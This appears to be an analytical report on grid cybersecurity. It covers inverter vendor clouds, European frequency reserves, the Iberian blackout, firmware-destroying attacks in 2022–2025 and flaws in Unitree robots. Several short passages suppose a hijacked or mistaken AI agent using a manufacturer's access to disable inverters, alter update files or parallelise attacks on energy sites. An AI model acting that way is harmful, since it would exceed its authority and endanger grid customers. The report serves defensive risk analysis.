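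Annual shipments are only a rough guide to this danger. They cover one year's sales, whereas inverters stay in service for many years, and they include inverters for large solar farms, which the manufacturer may be unable to reach. The European Solar Manufacturing Council (ESMC, 2025) said that Huawei and Sungrow already controlled remote access to 168 gigawatts of solar capacity in Europe, a figure it took from DNV's study for SolarPower Europe. If that figure also includes many large solar farms, the two companies could switch off considerably less.

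An inverter's brand name also doesn't always show who controls it. Sol-Ark inverters contain Deye hardware and software, but Sol-Ark says it manages them through its own platform and keeps the data in the US. That may be part of why the 2024 shutdown did not affect them. To find out how much capacity one break-in could affect, a regulator would have to count the inverters connected to each cloud in each country, and no public register provides these counts.

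Large companies have some security advantages. They can afford specialist staff, and Sungrow made its repair in one day, much faster than Solarman. DIVD, a Dutch group of volunteer security researchers, spent months trying to tell Solarman that login details for its systems were publicly available. According to DIVD's *CASE: SOLARMAN*, the company responded only after the Dutch and Chinese embassies became involved, and the details had been exposed for at least two years before somebody changed them. Splitting the market into many small clouds would reduce the largest possible loss but might leave more of them badly defended.

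### The industry's case for remote service

The Solar Energy Industries Association, the main US solar trade body, argues in *Inverter & Supply Chain Cybersecurity* that the danger should be kept in proportion, because attacks on solar and storage have been much less frequent and severe than attacks elsewhere in the energy sector. The public record supports this. The Japanese thieves wanted money, the Lithuanian intruders reached 22 customers, and the researchers at Forescout and Jakkaru reported their findings to the manufacturers. But the record mainly reflects what past attackers wanted, so it offers little reassurance about an attacker who wants to cause a blackout.

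Manufacturers can also point out that the connection makes rapid repair possible. Sungrow was able to close, in a day, a hole affecting hundreds of thousands of systems because the fault was in its own cloud and no owner had to do anything. The 800 Japanese devices show what can happen when repairs depend on each owner. Disconnecting inverters altogether would also have drawbacks. Even ESMC, which wants limits on Chinese manufacturers' access, says that modern inverters need an internet connection to perform essential grid functions or take part in the power market. The PV Tech opinion article *The hidden digital highways threatening critical solar PV infrastructure* calls remote access essential to daily operations but also one of the least governed parts of cybersecurity.

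Quick patches have not stopped new flaws from appearing. Sungrow had fixed all the flaws in Forescout's study by March 2025. On June 6 it patched a separate flaw in iSolarCloud that, according to DIVD (2025), had let a malicious user read all the data that connected devices sent to one of its servers. The login fault that Starkloff reported came to light in 2026. After each repair, anyone who found the next flaw before a well-meaning researcher did could have used it against the whole fleet.

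Patching also does not limit what a manufacturer may do with its own access. According to Deye, the check that disabled inverters in 2024 worked as intended, so there was no vulnerability to report or fix.

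## How much sudden loss of power a grid can absorb

In late August 2026, the European solar systems that Sungrow's administrator accounts could control were producing 17.59 gigawatts. Continental Europe keeps fast reserves to cover a sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts. A bigger loss would not necessarily cause a blackout, because other defences act once the reserves run out. But Spain and Portugal had a blackout in April 2025 after initial losses of less than 3 gigawatts, so the size of a loss is not enough to predict whether a blackout will follow.

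### Frequency, reserves and load shedding

Grids store little electricity, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. The current alternates at a frequency of 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America, and heavy spinning rotors in power stations help keep that frequency steady. When a power station or a large group of inverters stops, the remaining rotors give up some of their energy to cover the shortage. This slows them down, and the frequency falls. A grid with more rotating mass, or inertia, has more time to react. Solar panels have no rotors, so a grid that relies heavily on them usually has less inertia.

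Low frequency can damage generators, so they disconnect if it drops too far, which makes the shortage worse. Operators hold reserves to stop the fall well before that point. ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019), an agreement among members of the European association of transmission grid operators, lists several kinds. Frequency containment reserves act first and halt the fall. Restoration reserves then bring the frequency back to normal. Some of these start automatically, and operators activate others by hand, which takes at most 15 minutes.

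If the reserves are not enough, automatic load shedding disconnects blocks of customers until demand matches the remaining supply. Texas, for example, cuts off 5% of demand when the frequency falls to 59.3 hertz, a total of 15% at 58.9 and 25% at 58.3, according to *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019). Operators choose the blocks in advance and exclude hospitals. Load shedding keeps the generators running. If the whole grid collapses instead, operators have to restart it piece by piece, which can take days.

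### Europe's 3-gigawatt reserve

Operators in continental Europe have sized their containment reserves to cover a "reference incident", a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts of generation or demand. ARERA (2025), Italy's energy regulator, describes it as the worst combination of outages that the operators expected. According to ENTSO-E's *Explanatory Note for FCR Dimensioning*, this amount has proved sufficient. In January 2025 regulators approved a new probabilistic method that aims to cover imbalances likely to occur once in 20 years, but the reserve must still cover at least the reference incident.

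Operators therefore intend the grid to withstand a sudden loss of up to 3 gigawatts without cutting anyone off. ENTSO-E's *System Defence Plan* (2022) assumes that the reserves can keep the frequency within 0.2 hertz of the normal 50. Outside that range, operators rely on further automatic measures, including load shedding.

In 2023, two French nuclear plants disconnected at the same time and the grid lost 2.66 gigawatts, which is close to the limit. The frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz, well above the level at which load shedding starts, according to DNV's study for SolarPower Europe. If the drop grew in proportion to the loss, losing 4 gigawatts would lower the frequency to about 49.82 hertz. This is a rough estimate, since the response varies with inertia and a 4-gigawatt loss exceeds what the reserves have to cover. Still, it suggests that a simple loss of 3 to 4 gigawatts would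 not usually black out Europe.

Experts told Reuters that control of 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption in Europe. The article did not explain the figure, but it is close to the size of the reserve held to cover sudden losses of power. It is about 1% of the 338 gigawatts of solar capacity that Europe had at the end of 2024, according to TechCentral. DNV estimated that more than a dozen manufacturers each controlled significantly more than 3 gigawatts of inverters. However, solar systems produce much less than their capacity under cloud and nothing at night, so an intruder who controlled 3 gigawatts of capacity could usually remove less than 3 gigawatts of supply.

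The 17.59 gigawatts on Sungrow's platform are nearly six times the 3-gigawatt reference incident that the continental grid's reserves are sized to cover. If all those systems had been on that grid and had stopped together, the reserves would have fallen far short, and load shedding would probably have had to make up much of the difference.

### The dispute over hijacked appliances

Researchers have debated how well load shedding would work if household appliances caused a sudden rise in demand. Such a rise has much the same effect on grid frequency as a sudden loss of generation, so the debate is also relevant to inverters.

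*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) modelled an intruder who had taken over large numbers of internet-connected air conditioners, heaters and ovens. The researchers studied frequency on a simplified model with nine nodes and only 315 megawatts of demand, because they knew of no realistic large model open to academics. To study overloaded power lines, they used data on the Polish grid at its summer peaks in 2004 and 2008. When an overloaded line disconnects, its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too. A 1% rise in demand caused a severe cascade of this kind in the 2008 grid, but in the 2004 grid it disconnected one line and no customers. The researchers thought this might be partly because more lines were already heavily loaded in 2008.

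They acknowledged that they had not fully modelled existing safeguards such as preventive load shedding, so their cascades might represent only the worst case.

Huang and colleagues included those safeguards in their simulations. They modeled a real North American regional grid, which they had to keep anonymous, with more than 5,000 nodes and about 82 gigawatts of demand. Their program simulated the frequency after a disturbance, calculated the resulting voltages and line currents, and determined which equipment would disconnect and when. It repeated these steps until nothing more disconnected. In an earlier test on the nine-node model, a 15% rise in demand shut down every generator when they left out load shedding. With load shedding, the grid cut off 15% of demand and all the generators kept running.

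| Sudden change in demand | Soltan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | Poland 2008: 263 lines fail and 86% of demand loses power. Poland 2004: one line fails, no outage | No safeguard needs to act |
| 10% rise | Poland 2004: 11 lines fail and 46% of demand loses power | Load shedding cuts 5% of demand |
| 30% rise | Nine-node model: all generators disconnect | Load shedding cuts 25% of demand, and regions drift to different frequencies |
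| 20% or 30% fall | Nine-node model, 20%: all generators disconnect | Large model, 30%: a quarter of generation disconnects, then the frequency settles |

Huang and colleagues found the 1% result for Poland surprising, because grid rules require a grid to withstand the loss of any single component. Texas, for example, keeps at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together, and 1% of its peak demand was only about 700 megawatts. Huang and colleagues suggested that the Polish model did not meet the rule. Soltan and colleagues had argued that the rule offers limited protection, because extra demand affects different lines than the loss of a generator does. Huang and colleagues replied that a 1% rise spread across a grid would be unlikely to raise the flow on most lines by more than 1%.

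Huang and colleagues have the stronger case on frequency, because Soltan and colleagues had acknowledged that their analysis left out load shedding, and including it changed the outcome. It is harder to tell who is right about line cascades, because the two teams studied different grids and nobody outside Huang's team can inspect its model. Soltan's group later treated overloads as a problem that operators could plan for. *Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks* presents methods for setting generators' output so that such an attack would not overload any line, or so that operators could quickly clear the overload.

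Huang and colleagues found that such attacks could still do harm. In their 10% case, load shedding cut off customers using roughly 4 gigawatts. They assumed that every safeguard would work as configured, but noted that faulty settings had contributed to past blackouts.

### DNV's simulations of European inverters

DNV's study for SolarPower Europe examined inverters directly. It first used ENTSO-E's planning model of the 2030 grid to test whether a sudden change in solar output would overload lines or push voltages out of range. It then used ENTSO-E's 2024 model of the continental grid to compare how the frequency would respond to a sudden gigawatt-scale loss of solar output in a local area and across a wider region.

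The published conclusions appear to conflict. According to the executive summary, a "targeted compromise of 3 GW" can have significant implications for Europe's grid. In the chapter on the simulations, DNV calls the grid "quite resilient" to sudden losses of generation and cites the French incident as confirmation. The word "targeted" may explain the difference, because DNV's main concern in that chapter was voltage.

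Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and equipment without doing useful work. Inverters can supply reactive power, which raises the local voltage, or absorb it, which lowers the voltage. DNV warned that if a large amount of inverter capacity abruptly changed its reactive power, the voltage could swing fast enough to disconnect other generators nearby, even if the inverters kept producing electricity. DNV could not say how far or how quickly the grid's voltage controls would counteract this, and it considered large physical experiments unfeasible.

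DNV sensibly kept the scenarios and detailed results out of the public version for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check the 3-gigawatt figure. The public study supports a warning that manipulating 3 gigawatts of capacity could be dangerous in some circumstances, but it does not establish that amount as a threshold for a blackout.

DNV counted both outside hackers and companies that misuse their own access as cyber risks. A compromised AI agent with a manufacturer's permissions could have the same physical effect, and so could an agent that mistakenly sent a bad setting to the whole fleet.

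### How the Iberian blackout spread

A voltage cascade blacked out Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. The blackout was an accident. Spain's government found no evidence of a cyberattack on the grid operator, according to The Brussels Times' *Spain finds no evidence of cyberattack for blackout*, and later investigations found none either.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the collapse to a combination of factors. In the half hour before it, operators damped unusual oscillations in the grid, but their measures left less power flowing on some lines. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines tend to supply reactive power, so the voltage rose, though it stayed within the permitted range.

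At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada. The equipment had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss pushed the voltage higher. Nineteen seconds later, another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, followed within about a second by 928 megawatts across several provinces. Each loss raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. The three losses total about 2 gigawatts. EPRG (2026), an energy policy research group at Cambridge, put the total at about 2.5 gigawatts before load shedding began. Both figures are below Europe's 3-gigawatt reserve.

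Load shedding then started as designed because the frequency was also falling. But disconnecting customers left the lines even more lightly loaded and removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power. The Spanish government's report found that load shedding may have added to the overvoltage, according to Modern Power Systems. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said the defence systems had activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco.

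Spain and Portugal lost all the demand on their mainland grids, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. According to Digital Substation, restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance.

Several defences against high voltage were weak at once in the Iberian blackout. Many renewable plants kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than expected under the rules. Operators had to manually switch on shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, and only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Some generators also disconnected before the voltage reached the legal limit. ENTSO-E's president said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian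 blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

The Iberian case makes DNV's concern about voltage more credible, but it doesn't show that an intruder could cause such a blackout on purpose, because so many conditions had to coincide. The panel called the blackout the first of its kind in Europe. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that an ENTSO-E investigation had found that overvoltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia.

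### What the models leave out

Huang and colleagues included overvoltage protection, but they assumed it would act only at 1.3 times normal voltage. Spain's upper limit of 435 kilovolts is less than 1.1 times the nominal 400, and some plants disconnected below it. With Huang's settings, the Iberian cascade would probably never have started. Those settings may suit the grid they studied, but their reassuring results are weak evidence about a grid where generators disconnect at much lower voltages.

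Modellers also lack data on small solar systems. The Iberian investigators could only estimate how much generation was lost from units below 1 megawatt, and drew on one inverter company's records of household systems. EPRG says the causes of many disconnections remain unknown because operators can see so little of this equipment. A model that assumes the wrong inverter settings may miss a cascade. Manufacturers can correct poor settings remotely, as Enphase did in Hawaii.

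The published simulations mostly cover the first seconds or minutes after a disturbance, and none covers damage to the inverters themselves. An inverter that an intruder has only switched off can supply the grid again once its owner regains control, but one whose firmware the intruder has destroyed may stay out of service long after other power stations have restored the supply.

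## Attacks that destroyed device firmware, 2022 to 2025

Three attacks between 2022 and 2025 left many devices unusable until somebody repaired or replaced them. They hit satellite modems across Europe, home routers in the United States, and control equipment at Polish power plants. None caused a blackout, but they are some of the best public evidence on how recovery goes when a device can no longer start or connect. Only the Polish investigators found corrupted firmware. In the US, researchers inferred firmware corruption from the way the routers failed. The modems' firmware was apparently intact, but the modems had lost other data they needed to work.

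### Viasat's satellite modems

Early on February 24, 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of modems lost their connection to KA-SAT, a satellite that provides broadband in Europe. Viasat, the satellite's American owner, reported in *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) that an intruder had reached the part of the network where staff managed the modems. The intruder sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once, which overwrote data the modems needed to get online. Many of them disappeared from the network within about 45 minutes.

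The intruder needed only the ability to send management commands to the modems. Viasat found no evidence that anyone had tampered with firmware or misused the normal update process, so stricter signature checks on firmware would not have prevented the damage. Limiting what a management command could overwrite, or how many modems could receive one at once, might have reduced the damage.

Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems by March 30, even though it said a factory reset would fully restore a modem. It had repaired some modems over the air, but this works only if the modem can still connect. For the rest, Viasat considered replacement the most efficient way to restore service.

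The German manufacturer Enercon used KA-SAT to monitor its wind turbines. Euronews' *Satellite outage knocks out control of Enercon wind turbines* (2022) reported that 5,800 turbines, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts, had lost remote monitoring and control. The turbines, spread across central Europe, kept running. Their capacity was nearly four times the sudden loss that the continental grid's reserves have to cover. In a statement carried by Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*, Enercon said that only its own service staff had lost contact and that grid operators could still control the turbines, for example to reduce their output. An earlier statement in Evwind said that the turbines were running in automatic mode and could regulate themselves.

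On March 22, nearly four weeks after the attack, 618 wind farms were still offline, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. Many of the wind farms had no backup connection. By April 19 Enercon had reconnected over 95% of the turbines by replacing hardware or switching to mobile networks. US officials blamed the Russian military for the attack, according to press reports listed in CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*. The obvious target was the modems in Ukraine, not Enercon.

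### The American home routers

Between October 25 and 27, 2023, many customers of an American internet provider found that their routers showed a steady red light and would not connect. Customer support told them they needed a new unit. *The Pumpkin Eclipse* (2024), by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, describes the outage without naming the provider. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of routers of a US provider destroyed* identified it as Windstream, which serves mainly rural areas in 18 states. Windstream declined to comment.

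The best-known figure for this attack, more than 600,000 routers, is probably too high. It was Black Lotus Labs' original estimate, as reported by The Hacker News (2024). About a week after publication, Black Lotus Labs changed it to "hundreds of thousands" and said the attack had mainly hit ActionTec routers. Other makes had also vanished from internet scans, but possibly because the provider was trying to contain the damage. According to heise online, the scans had shown about 230,000 ActionTec routers at the provider before the attack. Black Lotus Labs counted about 179,000 fewer ActionTec addresses from one day to the next. These figures suggest a total closer to 200,000 than to 600,000.

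Nobody has recovered the code that did the damage. Black Lotus Labs inferred that attackers had corrupted the firmware, because a factory reset would have fixed most other faults, and it had high confidence that this was deliberate. One of its arguments was that a manufacturer's faulty update would normally affect only that manufacturer's models, but this became weaker once the revision left mostly ActionTec devices among those affected. A bad update distributed by the provider would also have stayed within one network. However, the researchers found that devices on the network had communicated with servers that spread known malware, so an attack still seems more likely.

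The attacker's motive is also unclear. Ryan English, an engineer at Lumen, told IT Brew (2024) that such attacks are rare because they don't earn the attacker anything. That is reassuring about criminals who want money, like the thieves who hijacked the Japanese solar monitors, but less so about a state that wants to cause disruption or an AI agent with unintended aims.

### Damage at the Polish wind and solar farms

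On December 29, 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. The January 2026 *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because the attackers sought only to destroy and demanded no ransom.

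At each farm, the attackers damaged equipment in the substation that connects the farm to the grid. The most important was the remote terminal unit, a controller that sends measurements to the regional grid operator and carries out the operator's commands. Most of the farms used Hitachi controllers, and the attackers installed corrupted firmware that made these restart endlessly. At farms with Mikronika controllers, they deleted the system files instead. In two cases they also disabled protection relays, the devices that detect electrical faults and isolate them. They changed the settings of other communication equipment, apparently to slow repairs.

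Some of the Hitachi controllers could have checked the signature on new firmware. Hitachi had added this check in a later software version, but owners had to switch it on, and none of the farms had. The check might not have been enough anyway, because it had a flaw that made it possible to bypass. Hitachi has since fixed the flaw.

### Why the farms kept generating

The grid operators could no longer monitor or control the Polish farms, but the farms kept producing electricity. The wind turbines and solar inverters have their own controllers, which can keep them running without outside instructions. Enercon's turbines had kept running in much the same way in 2022. If the farms had been set up to shut down whenever they lost contact with the operator, the same damage would have cut off their output.

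CERT Polska concluded that the attackers had enough access to risk disrupting generation. *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, by Dragos, an American industrial security company that took part in the response, suggests that attackers who knew each site's configuration better could disrupt generation in future. Generation therefore continued partly because of sound design and partly because of what these attackers knew or chose to do.

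CERT Polska also found that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid. The farms would have had to produce 100 megawatts each to reach the 3 gigawatts that Europe's reserves are meant to cover, and most onshore wind and solar farms are smaller than that.

Politicians and officials gave conflicting accounts of the danger. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that the system had never been at risk. But according to Zero Day's *Cyberattack Targeting Poland’s Energy Grid Used a Wiper*, Polish authorities said that a successful attack could have cut power to 500,000 people. Hessoun (2026), in *Cyberguerre*, attributed a similar claim about 500,000 homes to the British government. These statements don't strictly contradict CERT Polska's findings, since a local power cut is possible on a stable national grid. But the number is suspiciously close to the nearly half a million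 customers of the large heat and power plant, who stood to lose their heating rather than their electricity.

### The two heat and power plants

The attack on the large plant failed. Intruders had been active in its network since at least March 2025 and had stolen information about its operations. On December 29 they tried to erase the data on its computers, but security software made by the Slovak company ESET stopped them on more than 100 machines. ESET (2026) said it knew of no successful disruption.

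The attackers did stop machinery at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. This attack became public only in August 2026, in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. At about 7 a.m. the attackers stopped several industrial controllers and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, so the outage was short and no customer lost heat or electricity. The attackers remained in the network for more than two and a half hours after the repairs began.

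The plant's staff did not realise that this was an attack. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the staff attributed the event to a contractor's mistake and reported it for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the attacks elsewhere that day, but it needed more than three months to work out what had happened. Resetting the controllers had erased their logs. CERT Polska now encourages companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. Other companies may have recorded similar attacks as ordinary faults, in which case the public record understates how often they happen.

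The plant and the grid operator also shared a private mobile network. CERT Polska found that such networks in Poland commonly let any connected device contact any other, and believes the same is true in many countries. It advised companies to block such contact and to treat any private network they don't control as no more trustworthy than the internet.

### The dispute over who attacked Poland

Investigators blamed Russian groups but disagreed about which one. CERT Polska found that the servers and hijacked routers the attackers used largely matched those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which belongs to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, according to Utility Dive. The group had long shown an interest in energy companies, but nobody had publicly linked it to a destructive attack before.

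ESET examined the malware instead and attributed the data-destroying program to Sandworm with medium confidence. Sandworm caused power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and researchers commonly link it to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Dragos, with moderate confidence, blamed a group it calls ELECTRUM, which overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska had also noticed similarities to Sandworm's tools, but considered them too general to settle whether Sandworm was involved.

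Both sides could be right. ESET later stressed that its attribution covered only the data-destroying part of the operation, and that a different group might have done the preparation. In 2025, ESET had seen one group break into Ukrainian targets and then pass its access to Sandworm.

On July 13, 2026, the UK and the EU formally attributed the attack to the FSB's Centre 16, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026). Hessoun reported that they announced sanctions the same day. Poland's foreign ministry supported the EU's position, according to WP Wiadomości's *Stanowczy apel MSZ do Rosji. Chodzi o cyberataki* (2026). The attribution favours CERT Polska's account but does not rule out help from Sandworm.

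At the manufacturing company, the attackers used a malicious script that CERT Polska believes a language model largely wrote. It contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write, and it had no distinctive features linking it to a known group. Investigators often tell groups apart by their programmers' habits, so attribution may become harder as more attackers use AI to write their code.

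### CISA's lessons on firmware checks and passwords

In February 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued an alert about the Polish attack. The agency warned that "OT devices without firmware verification can be permanently damaged", according to the text in Manufacturing Business Technology. OT stands for operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA advised operators to prioritize updates that add firmware verification and, until they can install them, to have a plan for working without the devices. It also told them to change default passwords immediately and to require their suppliers to enforce such changes in future.

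The Polish evidence supports the advice on passwords more strongly than the advice on firmware. According to Utility Dive, all the control devices that the attackers exploited at the farms still had default passwords. At some sites, the computers that display the substation's state had a different password. The attackers tried and failed to get into these computers, which were not damaged. Firmware verification could have helped only where the attackers replaced firmware, not at the sites where they deleted files.

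At one wind farm, the attackers logged in to a mobile router even though the installer had replaced its default password, and CERT Polska could not determine how they got in.

CISA's emphasis on suppliers matters because the owner of a small wind farm may not have set up its equipment. CERT Polska reported that companies in the industry commonly reuse the same accounts and passwords at several sites. If an installer does this, one stolen password could give an attacker access to many farms, even if they have different owners and no common update channel.

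### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, an accident disabled far more devices than all of these attacks combined. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that used its software. The computers crashed, and many crashed again every time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the file had disabled 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed appointments and operations.

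CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but most of those already in the loop could not stay on long enough to download a correction. People had to delete the file from many of them by hand. By CrowdStrike's count, about 99% of the computers were online again ten days later.

CrowdStrike's review found that a bug in the program that checks such files before release caused it to approve the faulty file. The company had also sent the file to all its customers at once instead of starting with a small group. It has since introduced staged releases for these files.

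The case matters for AI agents because it required neither bad intentions nor skill at breaking into networks. Releasing updates in stages would limit the damage from an agent that made a mistake or was hijacked, if the agent could not skip the stages.

However, malicious damage is usually harder to repair. CrowdStrike published instructions within hours to help its customers recover, while the attackers in Poland reset equipment and changed passwords to obstruct repairs. Deleting one file fixed a CrowdStrike crash, but a device with corrupted firmware may need new hardware, as the American routers did.

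### Bulk damage, site-by-site damage and AI labour

The Viasat intruder damaged tens of thousands of modems through one management system, while the attackers in Poland had to get into each farm separately. With a management system, nearly all of the work is getting in and learning how the system operates, so damaging ten thousand devices takes little more work than damaging ten. The work grows with the number of sites when attackers have to enter each one separately. The American router attack could have used either method, since Black Lotus Labs never established how the attackers gained access.

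Attackers can already automate part of the site-by-site work. Dragos pointed out that small energy sites often have standardised configurations, which makes an attack repeatable. CERT Polska found signs of automation at the Polish farms, but it was crude and, if it failed on one device, did not continue to the others in that part of the network. The attackers did more at the smaller heat and power plant, where they stopped a turbine after studying the plant's network for about a week.

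Suppose stopping generation at each of the 30 farms had also required a week of study. One expert would have needed 30 weeks, while 30 AI agents working in parallel could finish in one week, if they were capable of the work. In an attack through a single management system, the agents could save only the one-time effort of getting into that system and understanding it. AI agents should therefore save much more effort in site-by-site attacks, at least where the sites differ. If the sites are identical, a simple script may already be enough.

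There is little evidence of this in Poland so far. CERT Polska reported only one likely use of AI, the script at the manufacturing company, and part of it ran slower than a simpler version would have. More capable agents would still face obstacles. Some of what an attacker needs to know about a plant may be recorded only in paper drawings or known only to its staff, and every failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice.

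Defenders can use AI agents too. Dragos noted that small energy sites operate on tight margins, which often limits what their owners spend on security, and that many are too small for the rules for larger plants to apply. Owners have often skipped the tedious work of finding and changing default passwords at hundreds of such sites. AI agents could make this work affordable, though an agent with the passwords to hundreds of sites would itself become a central point of failure.

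Attacks through vendor clouds are still a larger danger than site-by-site attacks. The Polish attackers reached about 30 farms, far fewer than the number of systems that one Sungrow administrator account could control. Labour costs would also barely limit an AI agent that already managed devices through a vendor cloud.

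## Robots that share firmware or a vendor cloud

The Chinese company Unitree Robotics makes robot dogs and humanoid robots that run closely related firmware. Since March 2025, researchers have published a series of flaws in these robots, several of which could let an outsider take complete control. In February 2026, a man in Barcelona found that the access token for his own robot vacuum, made by another Chinese company, also gave him access to about 7,000 others. Unlike an inverter, a robot can move around a room, watch and listen. But the robots on sale in 2026 are too few and too dependent on people to do much physical damage beyond their immediate surroundings.

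Researchers focus on Unitree's robots mainly because they are affordable and easy to buy, as Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The number of flaws found in these robots therefore doesn't mean they are less secure than other companies'.

### The remote access service in the Go1

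In March 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dog contained an undocumented remote access service. Another company provided the service, which started automatically with the robot. According to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from the Austin hacker group AHA!, anyone with a valid key to the service could take complete control of a Go1 and use it to get into the network it was connected to, even if that network had a firewall.

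Makris and Finisterre confirmed the flaw by testing it on each other's robots. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that people could also see where Go1s were and watch their live cameras without logging in. Taking full control this way would have required the robot's password, which was easy to get if the owner had kept the default. Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable at some point, but the researchers did not show that anyone had spied on them.

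They also could not tell whether Unitree had intended to create a backdoor. Makris told Axios that the cause might simply be "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called it an intentional breach of national security, which went further than the evidence. The evidence that the backdoor exists is still much stronger than the evidence for the radios that Reuters reported in inverters, because it includes a named product, named researchers and a working test.

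Unitree was told of a suspected backdoor through Twitter in December 2023. It quietly withdrew the key on March 23, 2025, two days after the researchers went public. It later told Axios that it had shut the service down completely and that its newer models were not affected. It also said that hackers had illegally obtained the key and used it to change data and programs on a user's machine, though it is unclear whether Unitree meant the two researchers. AHA! advised owners to disable the service anyway, since Unitree could issue another key.

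### One flaw in four models

On September 20, 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a new robot on their Wi-Fi. It affected four newer models, the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Anyone within Bluetooth range could exploit it to take complete control of the robot, including its software. The robots encrypted this connection, but they all used the same keys, so anyone who extracted the keys from one robot could use them on the rest.

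The flaw affected both robot dogs and humanoids because all Unitree models use firmware derived from one codebase, according to the US government's vulnerability database (NVD, 2025). The codebase has two main branches, one for the G1 humanoid and one for the Go2 dog. The two kinds of robot need different software for walking, but both have to join a Wi-Fi network, and a manufacturer has little reason to write that part twice. Each new product then inherits any mistake in the shared code. Shared firmware can also make repairs easier, since one correction may work for every model, but the manufacturer still has to release it for all of them and owners have to install it.

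The researchers' published attack only restarted a robot. Makris argued that an attacker could do much more, such as install software that secretly sent out data and blocked later firmware updates. The owner might then be unable to repair the robot remotely. The researchers also argued that an infected robot could search for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and infect them automatically. They did not report letting an infection spread this way.

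Unitree handled the disclosure badly. The researchers first contacted the company in May 2025, made little progress, and stopped receiving replies in July. On September 29, nine days after they published, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris was particularly worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing a Go2 and who he said had ignored his attempts to warn them.

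### Firmware that anyone could alter

In February 2026, AHA! published a more basic problem that Makris had found with Unitree's updates. Unitree encrypted its firmware files, but anyone could work out the key from information in the update software. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a robot had no way to verify that Unitree had made a file, and would accept any file in the right format.

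Encryption hides a file's contents, but it was the wrong tool for this purpose. The robot must hold the key to decrypt a file, and with this kind of encryption the same key can also produce new files. AHA! suggested code signing as a remedy, which would leave no key on the robot that could produce new files.

NVD (2026) stated that the flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's products at the time. But it noted that there was no publicly documented way to install altered firmware without the owner's knowledge, so an attacker would generally need special access to the robot first. AHA! did not notify Unitree before publishing, citing the company's past hostility to vulnerability reports.

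The missing signatures matter most if an intruder, or a compromised AI agent, can change files on the manufacturer's update server, because the robots would accept the altered files.

### The data that the G1 sends

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) called the G1 humanoid a "trojan horse" that continuously sent data to servers in China without notifying its operator. They recorded one robot's transmissions for ten minutes on September 9, 2025. Every five minutes, it sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes on its battery, orientation, the force and temperature at each joint, and which software services were running.

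That data describes the machine's condition in detail but contains no sound or pictures. The robot had software that could stream both from its microphones and camera. The researchers argued that someone could use it for spying, but acknowledged that their limited inspection had not confirmed that this happened. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a longer report by Mayoral-Vilches, was less careful and listed audio and visual data among what the robot sent to external servers.

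The study's figures leave the question open. A report of 4.5 kilobytes every five minutes averages about 120 bits per second, but the researchers measured about a million bits per second going to the main server. That would be enough for compressed video, though the traffic could also be something harmless or a measurement error. The study does not explain the difference.

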